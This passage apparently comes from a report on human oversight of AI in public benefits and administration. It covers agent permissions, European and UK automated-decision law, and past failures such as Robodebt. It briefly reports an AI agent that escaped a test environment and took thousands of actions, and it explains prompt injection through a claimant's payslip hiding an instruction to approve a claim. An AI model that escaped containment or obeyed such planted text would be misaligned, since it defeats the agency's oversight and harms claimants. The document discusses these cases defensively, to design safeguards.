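Other officials at the same conference objected. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said her office would always keep people involved, and Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said the agency's work was too complex for AI to replace people. They may disagree with Saini less than it appears, because Saini proposed handing over only "benign" decisions and said the government has to be able to explain and justify its decisions. Someone could accept that and still think that an agency's work as a whole needs people.

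Officials disagreed more sharply in October about keeping a human in the loop. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said his department no longer had the resources to do so. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal access and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a person must always be in the loop, as MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) also reports. He argued that whoever hands power to an AI system is still responsible for the consequences.

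Rojas shows that his department doesn't have enough staff to approve everything, but not that unapproved actions are safe. An agency short of staff could also let its agents do less. Phogat is right about responsibility, but approving every step may not be a good way to exercise it. The ten staff in the trucking example would each approve about 230 requests a day, nearly all of them correct, and people become less attentive under those conditions.

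Reviewers' time is better spent approving fewer actions and examining them properly. In its framework for agents, IMDA, the Singapore government's infocomm and media authority, advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the oversight still works.

Monitoring can't replace those checkpoints, because an agent may finish before anyone reads the log. The FedScoop opinion piece *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* describes a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that had escaped from a test environment took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. A benefits agent is much more limited, but it can also act faster than staff can check.

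### Setting permissions for one benefit claim

The opinion piece sorts AI systems into those that only advise, those that take reversible actions within narrow limits, and those whose actions have serious consequences. One agent can do all three within a single claim, so a benefits office should set permissions for each action. Approval beforehand is worth its cost when

e × d × h > k

where e is the share of the agent's actions that are wrong, d the share of those that the approver would catch, h the harm that a wrong action does before anyone corrects it, and k the cost of approving one action. All costs here are in minutes.

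Suppose 2% of actions are wrong and the approver catches 90% of those. A needless request for a document takes 15 minutes of a claimant's time, so approval prevents an average of 0.27 minutes of harm per request, too little to justify even a two-minute check. If the head of the office considers a wrongly stopped payment as bad as 40 lost hours, approval prevents an average of 43 minutes of harm per stop, which justifies a 20-minute review. Reversibility matters because it affects how much harm a wrong action does. The office can restore a payment within a week, but by then the claimant may have missed her rent.

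For the warehouse worker's claim, the permissions might look like this:

| Action | If it goes wrong | What the agent may do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a payslip | A wrong figure enters the file; easy to correct until someone relies on it | Copy the figures and link each one to the payslip | Checks a sample afterwards, and checks the original before any decision against her |
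| Ask for a missing payslip | She wastes some time; an apology and a correction usually suffice | Send a standard request from a fixed list | Checks a sample afterwards |
| Draft a refusal | Harmless in the file; serious once sent | Write the letter from the caseworker's reasons, but not send it | Decides on the refusal first, then approves every letter beforehand |
| Stop a payment | She may fall behind with the rent, which back pay may not put right | Collect the evidence | Does it personally |

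Asking for a document is low-risk only if missing the deadline has no serious automatic consequences. If the benefits office could suspend payments over a missed deadline, as DWP can in its Targeted Case Review, a request sent to an old address could leave a claimant with no money. The agent should be able to send a reminder when a deadline passes, but a caseworker should have to find out why the claimant hasn't replied before anything happens to her payments.

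For refusals, it matters whether the caseworker decides before the agent drafts the letter. If the agent drafts first, she can agree by pressing a button but has to write a new letter to disagree. The same imbalance arises when only overrides need written reasons. If she decides first and notes her reasons, the draft can save her typing without suggesting the answer.

The office should enforce these limits through the agent's access rights, because an agent may not follow a written instruction. Rojas told the October meeting that he would not give an agent his own privileges. Another speaker, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal, warned of prompt injection, in which outside text that the model reads changes what it does. A claimant could upload a payslip containing a hidden instruction to approve the claim. Fernandez recommended dividing the work among several agents,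 each with only the privileges it needs, and giving staff a way to stop them. In the benefits office, the agent that reads payslips would then have no access to the payment system.

Even a minor action needs a limit on volume, because an agent can repeat one mistake thousands of times. Suppose the office lets the agent send 400 document requests a week, and a senior caseworker checks 40 of them at random. Without the limit, the agent could send a year's requests before she checked any. If a fault affects 5% of the requests, about 20 people receive a bad request that week, and she has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one. If the fault affects only 1%, her chance falls to about a third.

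## Settling who answers for the decision

If the benefits office wrongly refuses the warehouse worker's claim, a court or an ombudsman may ask what the caseworker did before the refusal letter went out. In much of Europe, what the caseworker did can determine whether the refusal was lawful, as well as who is blamed for it. The head of the office therefore needs to know what the law expects of a reviewer before she designs the reviewer's job.

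### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. A benefits agency will usually need a law that authorises the automation, because it has no contract with its claimants and a person who needs the money for rent can hardly consent freely.

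Under European regulators' guidelines, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an official merely presses a button at the end. The official's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and she must have the authority and competence to change the decision, according to the summary of the guidelines in Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils.

The Court of Justice of the EU went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could decline to explain the decision because the lender had made it, even though the lender couldn't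 explain how the score was calculated. Austria's data protection authority has since relied on the ruling against another credit agency, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. In VwGH (2026), Austria's supreme administrative court likewise asked whether the automated result plays a decisive role in a decision about the person, even if someone else makes that decision.

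The same reasoning could apply to a public agency. If caseworkers refused nearly every claim that scored above 0.25 and didn't open the files, a court could treat the score as the decision even though a caseworker had signed each letter. The SCHUFA ruling sets no percentage at which influence becomes strong. A high rate of agreement between caseworkers and the score wouldn't settle the matter either, so the agency would need evidence of what caseworkers did.

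Breaking Article 22 can lead to large fines. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers who were suspected of fraud or had customer ratings that were too low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Cutting off a driver's income on suspicion of fraud is much like a public agency suspending a benefit.

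### Britain's rules since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* later replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

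Article 22B keeps a general ban, with exceptions, only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, or that rely on one new legal ground for processing data. For other solely automated decisions with significant effects, Article 22C's safeguards require the agency to tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and have a human intervene if she asks. Article 22D lets a minister declare, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of case do or do not involve a person meaningfully.

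A British agency can therefore refuse an ordinary housing claim without a caseworker, if it has a lawful basis and provides the safeguards. A disability claim relies on health data, so the agency must also meet one of the conditions for an exception. Shoosmiths points out that agencies have lost an incentive to involve a person before the decision. For many claimants, human review will now begin only when they ask for it, which does little for someone who doesn't understand the decision letter or is too ill to reply.

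Police forces work under a parallel set of rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), which cover only adverse decisions. A force can also withhold the safeguards where, for example, they would obstruct an investigation, provided that someone meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. The intelligence services have a weaker test, under which they are exempt from the restrictions on automated decisions if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. An officer who could have intervened but never looked would apparently satisfy this test, whereas "meaningful" in the other rules requires more than an opportunity.

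*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance published by the data protection regulator (ICO, 31 March 2026), sets out how a human reviewer should be involved. For every decision, she should assess the case while she can still change the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should also understand the system's logic and limits and take account of the relevant data. The organisation should record how she was involved. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. Spot checks don't count for the cases nobody checked, so if a senior caseworker re-examines one refusal in ten, her review doesn't count as human involvement in the other nine.

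The draft also treats approval of a benefit as a decision with a legal effect. On that reading, the invented office made a solely automated significant decision when it paid the claim that scored 0.12. It would need the Article 22C safeguards even for approved claimants, some of whom may dispute the amount.

This guidance was not final in early December 2026. The ICO's publication schedule listed the final version for "Winter 2026", and its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the guidance forthcoming on 13 November. By then the regulator had a new name, the Information Commission, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. An agency can design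 its reviews around the draft but should expect some details to change.

An agency can't meet the test by calling its software "decision support". The regulator talked to more than 30 employers about recruitment tools, and many described theirs that way. It often found no meaningful human involvement in practice, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Surveys that ask organisations about their own oversight may miss this. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites one in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked automated outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight.

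### The EU AI Act and the American rules

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when no person is involved in the decision or their involvement makes no difference. The EU's AI Act also regulates systems whose results a person reviews. Its high-risk uses include some that control access to essential public services, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page explains. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits.

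Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that builds the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the agency, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them.

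These duties make it possible for an official to correct a mistake, but they don't require proof that officials do so. The logs may not help much, because they record what the system did but not necessarily why the caseworker agreed with it.

Agencies also have longer to prepare, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the Act's duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. The delay gives standards bodies time to write the technical standards, according to Data Protection Report, a blog on data law. Until the duties apply, Article 22 remains the main EU rule on human involvement in benefit decisions.

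The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies instead follow a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system whose output largely determines the result is therefore covered even if an official is involved. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. They must stop using any that don't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

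The memorandum doesn't bind state governments, which run unemployment insurance and much of the welfare system, but the Constitution does. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The ruling came long before learned models, but it gives a claimant the chance to put her case to an official who has not yet finalized the decision.

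### Green's case against requiring oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that many rules of this kind do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies let governments use algorithms for serious decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
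2. That condition protects the public only if people can reliably tell when the algorithm is wrong and correct it.
3. Research shows that they can't. They accept bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations of the algorithm's output don't solve the problem.
4. The condition therefore offers little protection, but it makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt.
5. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the supplier can point to the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

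Green concludes that requiring oversight can be worse than useless, because the requirement removes a reason for rejecting the tool and moves responsibility to people who have little control over the tool.

The last step resembles what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology. One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A control room light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and operators took this to mean that it had closed, but it was stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the designers had given them a misleading display.

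The larger benefits office could easily create such a zone. At the lower threshold, each caseworker has 53 minutes for a review that takes two hours. If she confirms a false alarm, her name is on the file, but not the name of the manager who lowered the threshold.

Critics can challenge Green's third premise with some of the evidence on how officials use advice. Allegheny's hotline staff noticed many risks that faulty scores had missed, for example. But Green needs to show only that an agency can't count on such corrections. The evidence on bail judges supports that weaker claim, since most of them did worse than the algorithm they could overrule.

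In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that correcting errors is only one of several jobs a law might give a person. Others include giving reasons, treating people with dignity, slowing the process down and taking responsibility. A claimant may benefit from explaining her hours to a caseworker even if the caseworker is no better than the model at spotting errors. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does little to defend a law that just requires "human oversight", because nobody can tell whether a person is doing the job unless the law or the agency specifies what it is.

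Whether oversight legitimises a bad tool also depends on what the agency would have done if oversight were not required. If it would have rejected the tool, the requirement did harm by making adoption easier. If it would have used the tool with nobody checking, even mediocre oversight could help.

Under Green's alternative, an agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify doing so in writing, with evidence that the tool suits the decision and that the planned form of oversight works. The agency could adopt the tool only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved the justification.

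Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the tool, and comparing how the person, the model and the team handle old cases would supply much of the evidence. But a test before launch can't show how carefully reviewers will read after a year of finding hardly any errors. Public approval also does little for a claimant with an unusual problem, whereas Article 22 gives her a right she can enforce in court. It would be better to require Green's evidence in addition to the individual right, and to stop treating the presence of an official as evidence in itself.

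### Four reviews that failed

Three of the best-known failures involved hand-coded rules, so they were not strictly decision teams. Only the Dutch case included a learned model. These cases still show what a review can lack, because the official would have much the same role with either kind of software.

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the fortnightly income that benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefit from January to June. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would flag A$1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefit, although she earned nothing in that time.

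Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, compliance officers investigated income mismatches and could ask employers for payroll records. From 2016, an online system left it to welfare recipients to explain the mismatches. If they didn't, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found the scheme neither fair nor legal. A federal judge approved a settlement with the victims in 2021 and put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

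No official gathered the facts before the government claimed the money. Later review helped some of the people who used it, because tribunal members set aside debts based on averaging. An appeal by the department would have led to a public test of the method, but the department didn't appeal and kept raising debts in the same way. Reviewers who can correct only one case at a time can't fix a faulty rule if nobody above them has to respond.

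Michigan's unemployment agency automated its findings of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. A federal appeals court set out the claimants' account in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The software, known as MiDAS, looked for discrepancies and sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system found that she had committed fraud, and she had to repay the benefit and could owe a penalty of four times the amount.

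The agency later reviewed its findings, and Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Of 40,195 findings made by the software alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which a person had played some part, 44% were wrong. The first problem was that most findings had no human review. The cases were not randomly assigned, and staff may have handled the ones that were easier to get right, so the 41-point gap doesn't measure how much human involvement helped. But the 44% error rate suggests that adding a person would not have been enough. An official who checks only whether the questionnaire came back, for example, can't find out whether someone meant to cheat.

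In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority found many of the affected parents by investigating childcare agencies and their customers, but it also used a model to select high-risk applications for officials to examine manually. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no information about why an application had scored high, so they couldn't tell whether the reason was a missing document or something that should never have counted. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data.

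Officials also lacked the power to make a proportionate decision. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the report of the parliamentary committee of inquiry, described an all-or-nothing approach. Parents who had failed to pay or document a small part of their childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's allowance. The highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. A careful official who discovered that a family had made an honest mistake over €100 might still have had to demand €10,000. The committee criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

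Poland's employment offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles in 2014. A clerk asked each jobseeker 24 questions, and software used the answers to assign a profile, which determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile were eligible for very little. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. Its study, *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), links this to clerks' lack of time, fear of a supervisor's reaction and belief that the computer was objective.

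Such a low figure limits how many errors clerks can have corrected, though it doesn't prove that they failed. If one profile in ten was wrong, clerks corrected at most 6% of the errors, even if every change they made was right. They had the power to change the result but lacked the time and backing to use it. Poland abolished the profiles in 2019, after state auditors criticised them and the Constitutional Tribunal objected to their legal basis.

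Elish's idea only partly fits these cases. The burden fell first on the people the software had classified, many of whom had to prove they were not cheats. Later, the inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch scandal directed much of their criticism at ministers and senior officials, and the Dutch cabinet resigned. A caseworker is more likely to take the blame when a single case goes wrong and nobody notices that it is part of a pattern.

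### A test of real review

The laws and the failures suggest five questions about any human review:

- **Power:** Can the reviewer change the outcome, including by choosing a milder one, without facing obstacles that she would avoid by agreeing?
- **Information:** Does she see the evidence behind the score, and can she get what is missing before the decision takes effect?
- **Time:** Does she have long enough for a difficult case as well as an average one?
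- **Competence:** Does she know the law and the model's typical mistakes well enough to recognise a wrong result?
- **Records:** Do past cases show that reviewers found wrong results and changed them?

Article 26 of the AI Act and the British draft guidance both address authority and competence. The question about time comes mainly from the Polish offices, since neither text sets a minimum review time. Records matter because a reviewer may have everything she needs and still sign whatever appears on the screen. An agency can answer the question about records from its random checks of cases where reviewers agreed with the system or overrode it.

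A single "no" makes the review unreliable, since even a well-trained reviewer with full authority can't do much in 30 seconds. The test also helps settle who should answer for a mistake. If the reviewer had the power, information, time and competence to prevent it, it is fair for her to answer for her part. If she lacked any of these, the accountable official should answer, because only someone at that level can change the threshold, the staffing or the rules.

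Austria's public employment service is a good case for the test because its tool did a similar job to Poland's and a court has examined the safeguards. The tool uses personal data to estimate jobseekers' job prospects. The data protection authority banned it in 2020, and the supreme administrative court then overturned a judgment in the employment service's favour. IOE's *Austria* presents that ruling as confirmation that the tool makes automated decisions, but Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court called for a fresh review. On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court found that the tool did not breach the GDPR, because the decision remained with advisers.

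| Question | Evidence from Austria |
|---|---|
| Power | Advisers have full authority to decide and can override the result |
| Information | Advisers must talk to each jobseeker, discuss the result with her and record any disagreement |
| Time | The safeguards guarantee a conversation, but the published summaries mention no minimum length |
| Competence | The service trains advisers to make independent assessments and avoid bias |
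| Records | The service plans to monitor whether advisers accept the result routinely, but the 2020 ban cut short the tool's use |

The details come from Shoosmiths, PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* and NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a German presentation on AI in public administration. The presentation describes the score as a "second opinion" that leaves out important factors an adviser can judge only in person. The Polish clerks also met the jobseeker, but the Austrian adviser has to discuss the result with the jobseeker, who can then point out what the tool has missed.

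As designed, the Austrian review meets the requirements for power, information and competence. The court could find it lawful on that basis, but the design can't show whether a busy adviser will disagree with the score when she should. If the service brings the tool back, it should record how long each conversation lasts and have experienced advisers reassess a random sample of jobseekers without seeing the score. If ordinary advisers miss most of the errors this sample reveals, and miss them more often when conversations are short, the service will need to give advisers more time or stop using the tool.

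## Organising analysts, caseworkers and managers around the model

An adviser can't give herself more time for each jobseeker, and a caseworker who keeps seeing the same false alarm can't retrain the model. Both depend on colleagues who can make these changes, but those colleagues first have to hear about the problem.

### Jobs beyond the reviewer and the model

Suppose the tax authority starts sending its records to the benefits office a month later than before. Seasonal workers whose jobs have just ended now appear to earn more than they declare, so the model flags their claims. Each week, every caseworker checks the payslips and correctly clears two or three of these claims, but the model keeps flagging others like them by mistake.

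The analyst could fix the model by adding the date of the tax record to its data, but she works with scores and never sees a payslip. A translator has to tell her which flags keep turning out wrong for the same reason, and explain to the caseworkers what goes into a score. The complaints officer may notice the pattern sooner, because claimants write to her when a check delays their money. But she will notice it only if she sorts complaints by cause as well as settling each one.

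The process owner is responsible for changing how claims move through the office. She could, for example, hold back every flag that depends on an old tax record until the analyst has corrected the model. If the model belongs to an outside company, a supplier manager has to get the company to correct it. He will find this hard unless the contract gives the office the right to see test results, be notified of new versions and access the logs.

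One person may do several of these jobs in a small office, as long as reports get an answer. If the complaints officer finds 14 complaints with the same cause, the process owner should have to reply by a fixed date, and the accountable official, who is legally responsible for the decisions, should see the reply. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, tribunal members set aside debts one at a time while the department went on raising others by the same method. If the process owner's appraisal depends on how many errors the office finds, she has little reason to worry about how many honest claimants the office checks.

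### When the translator replaces the model

Managers may find the translator's work the hardest to supervise, because they see only what he passes on. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva's *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* reports on 31 months of fieldwork at the Dutch police. The police's own data scientists had built a model that divided the country into small squares and estimated where burglaries, car thefts and other common crimes were likely in the coming week. Local police managers relied on intelligence officers to study the resulting map for them. These officers were back-office staff who had previously searched databases for colleagues on the street.

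At first the intelligence officers copied out every forecast. This took 168 menu selections each week, and managers found the list too long to use. The officers then tried to learn why a square on the map had turned red. One explained that patrols were the right response to a forecast based on past burglaries, while advice about better locks suited one based on residents' wealth. The data scientists sent a list of the variables but did not show which ones had produced a given forecast. They thought the calculation was too complex for people to follow.

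They could probably have done better than that. The model used logistic regression, in which

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Here p is the chance of a crime, each x is one of 47 facts about a square, and each b is the weight the model learned for that fact. An analyst can therefore list the terms that raised a particular forecast most. The list is only a rough guide when the facts overlap, as house prices and residents' ages may, but it would have answered much of the intelligence officers' question.

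Without an answer, the intelligence officers turned to police reports and talked to patrol officers. They cut the weekly list from an average of 28 time slots to five, and from 56 areas to two. They removed burglary forecasts for places with no burglary the week before, although a forecast may be most useful where nobody expects a crime. Managers also urged them to name possible suspects, and they did, which brought back the kind of information about individuals that the police had kept out of the model to prevent profiling.

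The intelligence officers eventually got a simple spreadsheet tool that analysed past crimes, and they based their advice on that. They looked at the model, if at all, only to confirm what they had already concluded, which is a form of selective adherence. They gave managers a single slide that didn't say where the advice came from. The managers usually followed the advice and did not know that it was no longer based on the model.

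Waardenburg and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of the intelligence officers' advice with that of the model's, so the officers may have improved on the model or made things worse. Some of the officers' criticisms of the model seem sound. If a family was out from 8:00 to 18:00 and came home to a burglary, the model apparently treated 8:00 as the time of the crime, which would explain why it forecast so many morning burglaries. The data scientists, who worked in another building and met the officers about twice a year, dismissed this objection.

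The station also won an award for cutting burglaries by 47% in a year, and its managers gave the model much of the credit. By then the intelligence officers were already deleting and rewriting its forecasts, and burglary may have fallen for other reasons, so the award is not evidence that the model worked.

This case covers only one police station, but the remedy is simple enough for any agency to adopt. The agency can keep the model's original list next to the translator's version, with a reason for each change. Managers would then know which recommendations came from the model and which from the translator, and the analyst would learn which faults recur. The agency could also use this record to check the translator's changes as it would any other overrides.

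### Where to put the analysts

The Dutch data scientists were far from the police station partly because the police had put them in a central team. An agency can also place analysts among its caseworkers or hire a company to do the work.

A central unit lets agencies share scarce skills. The UK's Public Sector Fraud Authority has a data team that helps other government agencies map the data behind their schemes and find the gaps, according to the job advertisement *Data Scientist*. A benefits office that needs an analyst for one day a week will struggle to hire a good one, but a unit that serves five such offices can employ one full-time. Colleagues in the unit can also check the analyst's work, and they may notice when two agencies make the same mistake.

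An analyst who sits with the caseworkers will hear about the late tax records sooner, but the office may come to depend on her. For *Navigating Power Dynamics in the Public Sector through AI-driven Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Mahroof, Weerakkody and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 managers and analysts at one large public institution. They found tensions among operational managers, analysts who served the whole organisation, and "hybrid" in-house analysts who understood both the technology and the institution. The hybrid analysts were gaining influence. The paper recommends building up other people's skills so that the institution relies less on the hybrid analysts.

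Some of that influence is deserved, since few others understand both sides. But a manager who can't judge the analyst's advice can't sensibly reject it, and the office loses the analyst's knowledge when she leaves. If each analyst has a 20% chance of leaving each year, an office with one analyst has a 20% chance of losing everyone who understands its model. With two analysts who know it well, the chance is 4%, provided that one departure doesn't prompt the other. A second analyst's salary, at the £43,760 to £47,413 that the Public Sector Fraud Authority advertises, would come to less than 50p for each of the larger office's 100,000 claims.

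A company can start quickly and spread its development costs over many customers, but its staff know less about local practice, and the agency may have to pay for every change. The agency still needs someone on its own staff who understands the model well enough to dispute the company's figures.

| Arrangement | What speaks for it | Main risk | What the agency should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central unit | Specialist skills, shared standards, colleagues who check the work | Analysts don't hear about faults that caseworkers see daily | A translator in each office and regular meetings with the builders |
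| Analysts in operational teams | Knowledge of the cases and quick corrections | Dependence on one or two people | A second person who knows the model; outside review |
| Outside company | Speed and shared development costs | Knowledge and control stay outside | A supplier manager with technical support and a right to the logs |

Developers are unlikely to manage without experts in the work itself, wherever they are placed in the organisation. In *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021) studied developers who built a hiring model at a large international organisation, so the evidence does not come from public agencies. The developers had meant to build the model without recruitment experts, but ended up alternating between excluding and including their expertise.

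Two similar agencies may also need different arrangements. Lorenz (2023), in *The hybrid work of public sector data scientists*, spent five months at each of two Dutch regulators. The data scientists at both combined an engineer's way of thinking with knowledge of the regulated field and a sense of politics and administration. But the mix differed between the agencies and changed over time, and Lorenz links these differences to different results. The best arrangement may therefore also change within one agency. An analyst might sit with the caseworkers while the office decides what to predict, then move to a central unit once the model mainly needs maintenance.

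### The work that a chatbot creates

Agencies often introduce chatbots to relieve staff of repetitive questions, but someone then has to look after the chatbot. *AI as an organizational agent to nurture* (Maragno, Tangi and colleagues, 2022) covers six chatbots at European public bodies, including two central agencies, a hospital and a municipality of about 31,000 people. The researchers interviewed 18 people, some several times, between September 2020 and October 2021.

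Each of the six bodies formed a small team of trainers. The trainers wrote clear answers, added the everyday words that citizens use in place of official terms, and worked out why the chatbot had failed to answer questions. At one agency they also considered when to take over a conversation. Trainers spent between 10% and nearly all of their working time on this. Interviewees thought that experience with the public and detailed knowledge of the service, including opening hours and exceptions, mattered more than technical skill.

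Several of the bodies had outside help with the technology. One worked with a university, another began with a supplier's free trial, and a third started with a local supplier. Sharing the work with a supplier seems sensible, because the supplier can provide the software but is unlikely to know how people in a particular town describe their tax problems.

Training a chatbot can take considerable staff time. The agency that began with a local supplier had a team of five, and its project manager said they spent 80% of their time training the chatbot, the equivalent of four full-time staff. The chatbot answered just over 22,000 questions in its first two or three years. If the team kept up that pace for two years, at 1,600 working hours each a year, it spent about 35 minutes on training for every question answered. The real figure may be lower, because the 80% may have applied only for a while,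 but the calculation suggests that the agency should have included the trainers in its estimate of savings.

Today's language models understand everyday wording much better and need fewer hand-written answers, but somebody still has to update the rules they draw on and deal with the questions they get wrong. The six cases may also give too favourable a picture, since Maragno and colleagues needed project managers willing to talk, and managers of abandoned projects may have been less willing.

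### What happens to the rest of the job

A model usually takes over some of a person's tasks and leaves others. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, August 2026 version) examines this in the UK Civil Service, using 2.7 million tasks extracted from 283,484 job vacancies published since 2018. Eight AI models estimated how much of each task current AI could do, on a scale from 0 to 1.

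Roles scored 0.36 on average. Differences between tasks within the same role accounted for 65.3% of the variation in these scores, while profession and grade together explained only 4.0%. For a caseworker, entering details from a form might score 0.7 and calming a distressed claimant 0.1. Her job title is therefore a poor guide to what AI could do for her, and an agency that plans by job title will misjudge many roles.

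The scores are the models' estimates based on job advertisements, which may leave out routine work. Fifteen specialists also scored 71 of the tasks. Their average scores ranked the tasks in much the same order as the models' scores (a correlation of 0.89), although the specialists often disagreed with each other. Older versions of two of the models gave scores about 0.1 lower, so the estimates will probably need frequent updating.

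Ledingham and colleagues then asked a language model to redesign 10,000 roles that had a high average score and a wide mix of tasks. The model removed tasks it classed as ones AI could do, replaced them, and filled any time left over. Administration fell from 30.0% of working time to 24.6%, and assurance, which includes checking and quality control, rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. In a 37-hour week, assurance would rise from about 3.2 hours to 5.4. Two-thirds of the replacement tasks explicitly involved checking AI output.

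In a second exercise, the researchers required the language model to remove one post from each of 80 teams, with 1,256 posts in total. The model never removed a senior post. Junior posts fell by 13.6% and middle-grade posts by 6.7%, while senior posts rose by 1.5%. The model's most common reasons were that a post had little decision-making authority or overlapped with colleagues' work.

A language model proposed all these changes, and the Civil Service has not carried them out. No manager or postholder checked the proposals, and the researchers, not the language model, decided that every team would lose a post, so the results don't forecast job cuts. They show what an agency might get if it asked for a redesign without saying what it wanted from its staff. The language model filled most of the spare time with trackers, routine summaries and sample checks, which AI could do more easily than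 the work that people kept. People's attention also fades during long stretches of checking when errors are rare.

In the study's data on real vacancies, jobs with a mean score one standard deviation higher had about 10% fewer postings in the second year after ChatGPT's release, at the typical rate of three a month. The comparison can't show that AI was the cause, but it fits with agencies adjusting gradually by leaving posts empty when people retire or resign.

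### What staff have to learn

The EU's AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, the knowledge that people need to use these systems sensibly. The European Commission proposed dropping this duty, but legislators rewrote it instead, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Since 27 July 2026, organisations that provide or use AI have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, as quoted by the company blog 9am.works. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) also explains.

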